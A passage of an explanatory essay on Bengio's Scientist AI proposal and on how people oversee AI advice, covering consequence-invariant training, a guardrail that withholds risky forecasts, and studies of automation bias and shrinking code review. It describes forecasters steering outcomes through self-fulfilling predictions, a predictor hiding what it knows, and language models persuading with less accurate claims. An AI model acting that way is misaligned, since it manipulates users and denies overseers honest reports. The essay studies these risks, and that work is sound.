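Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, has a much more ambitious plan for a predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, and developers could use it to check the actions of AI agents.

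The 2025 proposal deals with self-fulfilling predictions much as the counterfactual oracle does. Scientist AI could make forecasts as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. A guardrail could also withhold a forecast that would influence events unacceptably, for example by changing an election result.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the central component, the Predictor, in far more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that language models can acquire unintended goals from imitating people, who have goals of their own, and from training that rewards answers for their effect on raters. They want to remove the first source by changing the data and the second by changing the training.

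The data would separate facts from communication acts, which are records that somebody said something. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, with its source and date. One such record might be that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The Predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the Earth really does so.

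Suppose the claim that a certain diet cures cancer appears on a thousand websites. A model that learns to continue text may learn to repeat the claim. The Predictor would instead have to explain why it appears on so many websites. The explanations considered in training must include the possibility that the claim is true, but advertising might be a better explanation, especially if clinical trials found no benefit. A user who asked whether the diet works could then get a different answer from the one on most websites.

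The Predictor outputs a probability. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, the Predictor is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. It is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the data and a broad initial set of theories. A component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, like steps in a proof outline, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

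Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the evidence and how it models the world, not on the effects those answers will have. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance if the data are poor.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero compares a self-fulfilling forecaster to a Brazilian footballer who has to predict how his team will do at the World Cup. He could make sure he was right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to prevent a system from learning this strategy.

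The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers can't change its score in that round of training. Developers can't reward it for pleasing users, or release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often. In the bank example, this comparison could favour the version that started the panic. Developers may add the results of past forecasts to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records of what happened. The Predictor can still answer questions about the consequences of its own forecasts.

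The 2026 paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the original and relabelled questions the same answer under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line. If a forecaster publishes a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so the forecaster could steer the counter without being inaccurate. Left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant forecaster that pushes the counter right at −3 must push it left equally hard at +3. It can't guide the counter to +5 from every position, because that would require a push to the right at both −3 and +3. It could guide the counter to 0, because pushing inwards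 from both sides is symmetrical. The property therefore excludes many hidden targets but not all of them.

### Choosing a forecast or withholding it

In the 2026 design, the Scaffold, which is the program code around the Predictor, chooses whether to publish 0.02 or 0.95. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a run after each possible announcement and looks for numbers that would still be accurate once published. If there are several, it chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the number with the lower risk of harm. Under that rule it would publish 0.02. If no number would be accurate, it can publish the one that comes closest.

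The guardrail then checks whether the Scaffold should publish anything. The designers describe a harmful event, *H*, in ordinary language. The Predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the Scaffold releases the answer, *p*₁, and if it stays silent, *p*₀. The added risk is the difference in log-odds:

added risk = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)).

The Scaffold withholds a prediction if the estimated chance that releasing it would lead to the harmful event is at or above a threshold, α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to the harmful event, so the Scaffold withholds it.

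Because the guardrail measures added risk in log-odds, it can block an answer that adds little expected harm and release one that adds far more. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 5 to 30 per cent has an added risk of about 2.1, while one that raises it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has an added risk of about 2.3. With α set at 2.2, the guardrail would release the first answer and block the second. A much lower α would block both, but would also block many answers that add very little to the chance of harm.

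The comparison is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold needs separate analysis where withholding an answer is dangerous, as withholding a storm warning would be.

### What the safety theorem proves

The training method could produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if it does not reward harmful consequences. The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering.

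Sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If no more than one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short because an average across the bands can't exceed the highest value in any band. The theorem doesn't show that *C* and *R* are small, which is the difficult part.

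Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor serves as a safety check on a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. They give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

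Errors of this kind might well have a common cause. A predictor that never classified gradual encouragement as harmful could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one fault. If one predictor in 10,000 had the fault, *R* would be at least 1 in 10,000. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

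The case for a small *C* is that nothing in the training rewards harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common only through accidental correlations. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The wider safety argument also assumes that a perfect version of the Predictor would be safe when used with the guardrail over a long period, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

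### Objections and the state of the evidence

Some objections to Karnofsky's tool also apply to Scientist AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it.

The 2026 design only partly solves this. The Predictor estimates whether statements are true and does not write plans, and the guardrail might withhold an answer that would help someone build a dangerous agent. But a user could still put the Predictor in a loop like the one Tallinn described, where another program writes the plans and carries out whichever one the Predictor rates most likely to work. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor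 can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

The same forum post argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. Patients who take a drug may die more often because it harms them, or because doctors give it to the sickest patients, and passive records may not show which explanation is true. A commenter replied that a system could still rely on assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects, and on people's descriptions of causes, which are usually right. The post's author thought this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

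This objection is weaker if the data include randomised trials, because people have already carried out the interventions. The Predictor could also help scientists choose new experiments, but it would have to wait for somebody to run them, so it might learn more slowly than an agent that ran its own.

A third worry is that the Predictor might know something and not report it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts this possibility but argues that, with enough data and computing power, people could still trust its high-confidence answers. He adds that they should not take an action if the Predictor can't provide an answer about whether it is safe. He also could not completely rule out that the meaning of the Predictor's internal statements would drift. For example, "the patient is safe" might come to mean "a doctor would say that the patient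 is safe". Researchers could look for this by rephrasing questions and checking whether the answers remain consistent, although a consistent misunderstanding might go undetected.

Wiblin also reports that some critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late, because the leading companies are improving their systems so fast. Bengio replies that the new approach need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages. A guardrail would also be useful around other companies' agents. But the 2026 paper says that the full version should not start from an existing language model, so developers couldn't get the proposed guarantees just by converting one.

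The paper is theoretical and reports no trained Predictor or experiments. It specifies what the process that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's announcement mentions experiments that could test the assumptions. For now, the published case for Scientist AI rests on mathematics and informal argument, and the counterfactual oracle has had little testing beyond the test with fictional companies.

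### Who decides what to withhold

In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that deciding what counts as harm should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. People would write the description of *H* and set α, so they would have formal authority over the guardrail. But in each case, the Predictor's estimate would determine whether anyone saw the answer.

Suppose a health ministry asks how likely a drug is to run short in March. The harmful event is panic buying that leaves patients without treatment, and α is 1. The Predictor puts the chance of panic buying at 1 per cent if it withholds the answer. If it estimates that releasing the answer would raise this to 2.5 per cent, the added risk is about 0.93 and the ministry gets its forecast. At 3 per cent, the added risk is about 1.12 and the Predictor withholds the forecast. A difference of half a percentage point in the system's estimate therefore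 determines whether the ministry gets the forecast, and no official has judged whether the warning is worth the risk.

The Predictor also has to interpret the description of *H*. Officials may disagree about whether a two-day delay counts as leaving a patient without treatment. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty, which should make the guardrail more cautious. They admit that choosing the right harmful event is very difficult and that they have not resolved how to do it.

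The ministry would also find it hard to learn whether α was right. It would see any panic buying that followed a released answer, but it wouldn't find out that a withheld answer would have been harmless, just as a lender doesn't find out that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Officials who respond only to the mistakes they can see will tend to lower α and withhold more.

One way to give people more effective authority would be to let a small group read withheld answers, along with the harm estimates, and release those they thought worth the risk. Very few people should see the answer about the toxin. But the officials responsible for the drug supply could read a forecast of a shortage in private and order more stock before anyone had a reason to panic.

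## Why people follow recommendations they are free to reject

Letting officials read a withheld forecast gives them effective authority only if they will sometimes disagree with the system that produced it. Experiments suggest that disagreeing is difficult even for people who are trained to spot the system's mistakes and free to reject them.

Automation bias takes two forms, which psychologists call errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) and errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag). Researchers usually measure them by planting errors in the system's output, so that they know which recommendations people should have rejected.

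### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were more experienced physicians.

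Each participant received a recommendation for every recording, apparently from an AI system that had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited the recommendations. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

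Accuracy with the recommendations fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct whenever they rejected the recommendation. They rejected 58 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants who judged before seeing the recommendation did worse (52 per cent) than those who saw it first (65 per cent), which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

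The later recordings were not noticeably harder. Among participants who judged before seeing the recommendations, initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the system replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and this happened often enough to make the group's final answers less accurate than its unaided ones.

The physicians' confidence in their first answers also fell as the system got worse, even though those answers did not get worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's. Only six of the 48 mentioned the system's declining reliability without prompting, and only 18 reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed.

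The same people also rejected good advice. Anyone who accepted every recommendation in the first block would have scored 90 per cent. The participants scored 81.5 per cent, so they must have rejected between about a tenth and a fifth of the correct recommendations.

The experiment had no patients, medical histories or other tests, and real faults are usually subtler than a fall to zero accuracy. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Nobody can separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Even so, a hospital that relies on its doctors to notice when an advisory system breaks is relying on them to do something that most of these participants failed to do.

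### How advice gains influence

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency for a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. A doctor who reads "abnormal" before listening to a patient's heart may listen for a murmur and give less weight to signs that the heart is healthy. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, many people who answered before seeing the system's answer still gave up correct answers once they saw that it disagreed.

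Checking also takes effort. A doctor can replay a heart sound in seconds, but to check a chatbot's diagnosis she may have to reread the notes and look up two unfamiliar diseases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as a recommendation becomes harder to verify. *Black Box Warning* cites an older conclusion from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. An advisory system bought to save time saves the most when the reviewer does no checking, which is also when she catches the fewest errors.

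Errors of omission are harder to see in an audit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the accuracy of people reading scans fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Similarly, if the bank's software highlights suspicious lines in a loan application and marks a late payment but not a forged payslip, the officer may study the late payment and skim the rest. An auditor who looks only at visible recommendations will find none that the officer wrongly accepted. To include such cases in the correct override rate, the auditor has to count the absence of a flag as a recommendation to do nothing.

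Language models can state a wrong answer as confidently and fluently as a right one, and supply plausible reasons for it. Those reasons sometimes help a reviewer find mistakes, but they can also convince her that a wrong answer is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

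A reviewer may also follow advice that she thinks is wrong because of how her employer assigns blame. Suppose a loan officer puts the chance that a recommendation is wrong at *q*. If she overrides it and it was right, she receives an amount of blame *B*. If she follows it and it was wrong, she can point to the software, so she receives a smaller amount, *b*. She keeps her expected blame as low as possible by overriding only when

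*q* > *B* / (*B* + *b*).

If *B* is four times *b*, she overrides only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the two mistakes cost the bank the same amount, the bank would want her to override whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. When she is between 50 and 80 per cent sure, she follows recommendations that she believes are probably wrong, even though she has judged the files well.

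Employers can also create the opposite incentive. If they blame the reviewer for whatever the software gets wrong, making her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, *b* may be larger than *B*, and she will override too often. Nobody in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment faced discipline for disagreeing with the system, so blame is unlikely to explain its results. In a real workplace, blame for disagreeing would add to the other reasons for deferring.

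### Training, experience and planted errors

Experience gives people limited protection against following wrong recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign breast X-rays to categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

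These readers chose among several categories, so some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category. Their accuracy may therefore understate how often they disagreed with the system. But the most experienced readers chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a trial to test doctors who had been taught how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half of the physicians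 received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

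Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62 per cent of the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, so some of the physicians never saw its errors.

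The physicians in the trial could ignore the chatbot's recommendation or decline to open it, and they had studied how such systems go wrong, but the errors still lowered their scores. This shows that people can have almost complete formal freedom to reject advice without being well protected from its errors. The trial was small and used fictitious cases. It also had no group working without the chatbot, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

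### A wrong label that outlasts the evidence

The physicians in these experiments mostly judged one case at a time, without learning the result. In practice, a doctor sees what happens to her patients and might gradually work out that the software is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with two groups of physicians recruited online.

The 105 physicians in the first experiment treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

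The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, but the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for those labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. At the average treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 highly sensitive patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others. The difference arose entirely because fewer patients in the second group received a drug that worked. A careful physician could have discovered this by comparing only the patients she had treated, since 70 per cent of them recovered whatever their label. The label is close to a performative prediction, which changes the outcome it predicts, except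 that the label changed the recovery rates the physician needed to check it.

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. Recovery rates did not differ between the two groups, so anyone who compared them had direct evidence against the label.

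Vinas and colleagues accept a more charitable interpretation. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the invented disease. They may also have assumed that somebody had already validated the system. This is a good defence of the first few treatment decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a human expert, and an earlier study by the same researchers had found similar behaviour among members of the public. The results may therefore apply as much to labels in general as to AI. Either way, an adviser can influence what a decision-maker learns from a decision as well as the decision itself.

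### Cognitive surrender and persuasion

Some experiments outside medicine suggest that people often stop working on a problem once an AI system has answered it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as her own. They distinguish this from offloading, as when a person has a calculator do the arithmetic but keeps control of the reasoning.

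The participants solved seven puzzles of a type that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

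In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones. People with access were more confident on average than those without (77 per cent compared with 65 per cent), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This raised the correct override rate from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. The table gives the percentage of puzzles people solved. The chatbot columns include puzzles on which people chose not to use the chatbot.

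| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but the time limit did not reliably change how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

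People accepted 80 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers in the first experiment, but that figure overstates its influence and doesn't mean that four out of five people had stopped thinking. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and it is substantial for an assistant that nobody had to use.

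An adviser that argues for its answer may have still more influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Changing someone's political opinion is different from changing a credit officer's decision on a file she knows well, but a reviewer who can question her adviser may still come away more convinced without being better informed. A long discussion with the system is therefore not in itself evidence of careful review.

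### People also reject good advice

Researchers have extensively studied the opposite problem, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Shaw and Nave cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They also cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. Medical Economics reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

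People sometimes fail to act on correct advice, as the cardiologists did when they missed severe valve disease that their software had flagged. Sánchez describes another possible example, a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would have done much better if they had adopted its answers. This doesn't prove that they dismissed good answers, because they wrote their own questions and some may have asked poor ones.

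These findings are compatible with automation bias, since people's experience with a system affects how they treat it. People may avoid an algorithm after watching it fail, even when it remains the better guide. They have no such reason to doubt it if they never learn that a recommendation was wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues' participants received no feedback on their answers.

Another objection is that the error rates in these experiments are artificial. No hospital would knowingly keep a chatbot that was wrong in half its cases. When advice comes from a working model, the benefits can be much larger than the harm. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used written scan reports to classify fatty deposits in the arteries of the neck. Their most common error was to mistake the most complicated type of deposit for a less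 complicated one. With advice from the language model DeepSeek-R1, these errors fell from 88 to 21. Automation bias was still visible, but on a smaller scale. Of the junior physicians' 800 readings, 33 (4.1 per cent) were right without the model and wrong with it.

*Black Box Warning* reports that when software reading heart tracings wrongly identified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in about a quarter of cases. This implies that they correctly overrode the software roughly 75 per cent of the time, far more often than people did with breast X-rays or puzzles. Even so, patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of the cases.

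Experiments with high error rates exaggerate how much harm an ordinary system causes, because more of the advice is bad. But they may understate how likely people are to follow a bad recommendation, because frequent errors give people more chances to notice that something is wrong. A doctor who sees one error in 500 cases has little practice at finding errors and good reason to expect none, so she could override a smaller share of the bad recommendations than people do in an experiment where half of the advice is bad.

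### When following the advice is justified

It is often rational to follow a reliable adviser even when you can't check its advice. Suppose a doctor classifies 75 per cent of heart sounds correctly, a system classifies 96 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree on 270. The system will be right in 240 of these and the doctor in only 30. If she can't tell which 30, she should follow the system every time. She will then correct none of the system's mistakes, but she will be right in 96 per cent of cases instead of 75.

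Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study had heard that their system was 96 per cent accurate, so it was sensible to defer to it at first. Deferring becomes a bad policy if the system deteriorates. At 50 per cent accuracy, the doctor and the system would disagree on 500 of 1,000 cases, and she would be right in 375 of them. The disagreements would also give her a clue, because they would be almost twice as common as before. At zero accuracy, she would disagree with the system on seven or eight recordings in every ten, instead of the expected two or three. On this account, automation bias is a failure to respond to such evidence, not the initial deference.

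A low correct override rate does not by itself establish bias. An investigator also needs to know how well similar people do without advice on the cases the system gets wrong. Suppose people using the system get 30 per cent of those cases right. If similar people get 60 per cent right without it, the advice is replacing right answers with wrong ones. If they also get only 30 per cent right, the cases are hard and the advice has done no measurable damage.

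Following an adviser may be worth the harm its mistakes cause if its advice is usually good. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised the share of puzzles people solved by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. People therefore gained on average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. The chatbot was rigged to be right about half the time, and many people deferred to it, but its users still solved roughly 51 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone.

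The better people do on their own, the more accurate an adviser has to be to help them. For those who received bonuses and feedback, the chatbot had to be right about 53 per cent of the time. These calculations count every puzzle equally, so they don't apply to decisions in which some errors do far more harm than others.

Shaw and Nave changed the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which did more to raise the correct override rate. But people can hardly adjust their trust to a system's quality if they never find out when it was wrong, and many reviewers find out about only some of its errors. A loan officer who follows a bad recommendation to lend will eventually see the default and may learn to question the next one, but if she wrongly refuses a loan, she won't find out that the applicant would have repaid it.

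## How faster tools change the work left to people

Reviewers need time as well as feedback, but faster software usually leaves them less time. When a tool prepares every case, a person's job changes from doing the work to checking it. If the tool produces more than she can check, her employer may let software decide the ordinary cases while she sets the goals and handles the exceptions. The software then decides most cases. This can happen without anyone proposing it, since each step may seem like a sensible way to clear a backlog.

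### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the start of this change in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers who considered operators unreliable automated whatever they could and left operators the tasks they could not think how to automate. Operators had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed, and both tasks became harder because the system did everything else.

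Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for a year may have lost the timing that once let her adjust it smoothly. But when she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also starts without a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that.

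Watching an automated system isn't easy either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises when a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task. Bainbridge called the operator's job impossible in that case, because the operator has no clear basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to accept.

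Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for some work, because many answers are easier to check than to find. A manager who can't write a payroll program can still compare its results with last month's payslips. Her point applies best where checking an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it, as it often does with a medical scan.

### A day with five times as many cases

Bainbridge worried mainly about operators with too little to do, but a reviewer in an office may have too much. In a hypothetical example, the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each of 40 cases in a 480-minute day. A new tool raises the volume to 200 cases, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. Suppose that 5 per cent of cases contain an error, before and after the change, and that she catches 80 per cent of errors in a 12-minute review but only 30 per cent in a 2.4-minute one.

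| Arrangement | Cases a day | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, 12 minutes each | 40 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| With the tool, 2.4 minutes each | 200 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| With the tool, 12 minutes for a random fifth | 200 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

The reviewer's correct override rate has fallen from 80 to 30 per cent, although she works just as hard and has the same formal power to reject a case. She catches almost twice as many errors as before but misses more than 17 times as many. A manager who counts only her catches will wrongly think that review has improved.

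Reviewing a random fifth of the cases properly is even worse here, because nobody looks at the other 160. A random sample would be better only if she caught fewer than 16 per cent of errors when hurrying through all 200. If she can instead choose 40 cases that contain more than 37.5 per cent of the errors, she will catch more by studying them than by skimming everything.

A more accurate tool would also help, but with 2.4-minute reviews, its error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent to bring missed errors back down to 0.4 a day.

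The assumed fall in detection matters most, and it will vary between tasks. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiments did not reliably reduce detection, but people can answer a short puzzle in 30 seconds, whereas a loan officer can't read a 40-page file in two minutes.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have the best record of what happens to review when output grows, because their systems log who checked each change. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a proposal that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged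 per person within a year.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, mostly as individual developers gained experience with the tools. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these figures imply that the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

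Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, but her silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so the missing comments don't prove that she skimmed.

The original target was for output and did not require less human review. Late in the study, after reviewers had already fallen behind, the company chose to delegate the approval of some changes to software.

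The company's revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These findings don't show that quality held up, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. The revert rate is also harder to interpret when total volume is growing so fast.

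Flat revert rates are also a problem for defenders of human review. The reviews that disappeared may rarely have caught serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead. The study can't show which. Code review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, and a count of reverts wouldn't show whether that knowledge was being lost.

This was one company with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. He and his colleagues therefore treat the gain in output as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Other companies may have coped better with the reviews, but a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using AI to review code and having less difficulty keeping up. The paper also mentions a company, StrongDM,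 that openly chose delegation and instructed its agents that people must not review the code.

When people review AI-written code, they are not necessarily less thorough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But it also cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

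### How people supervise coding agents

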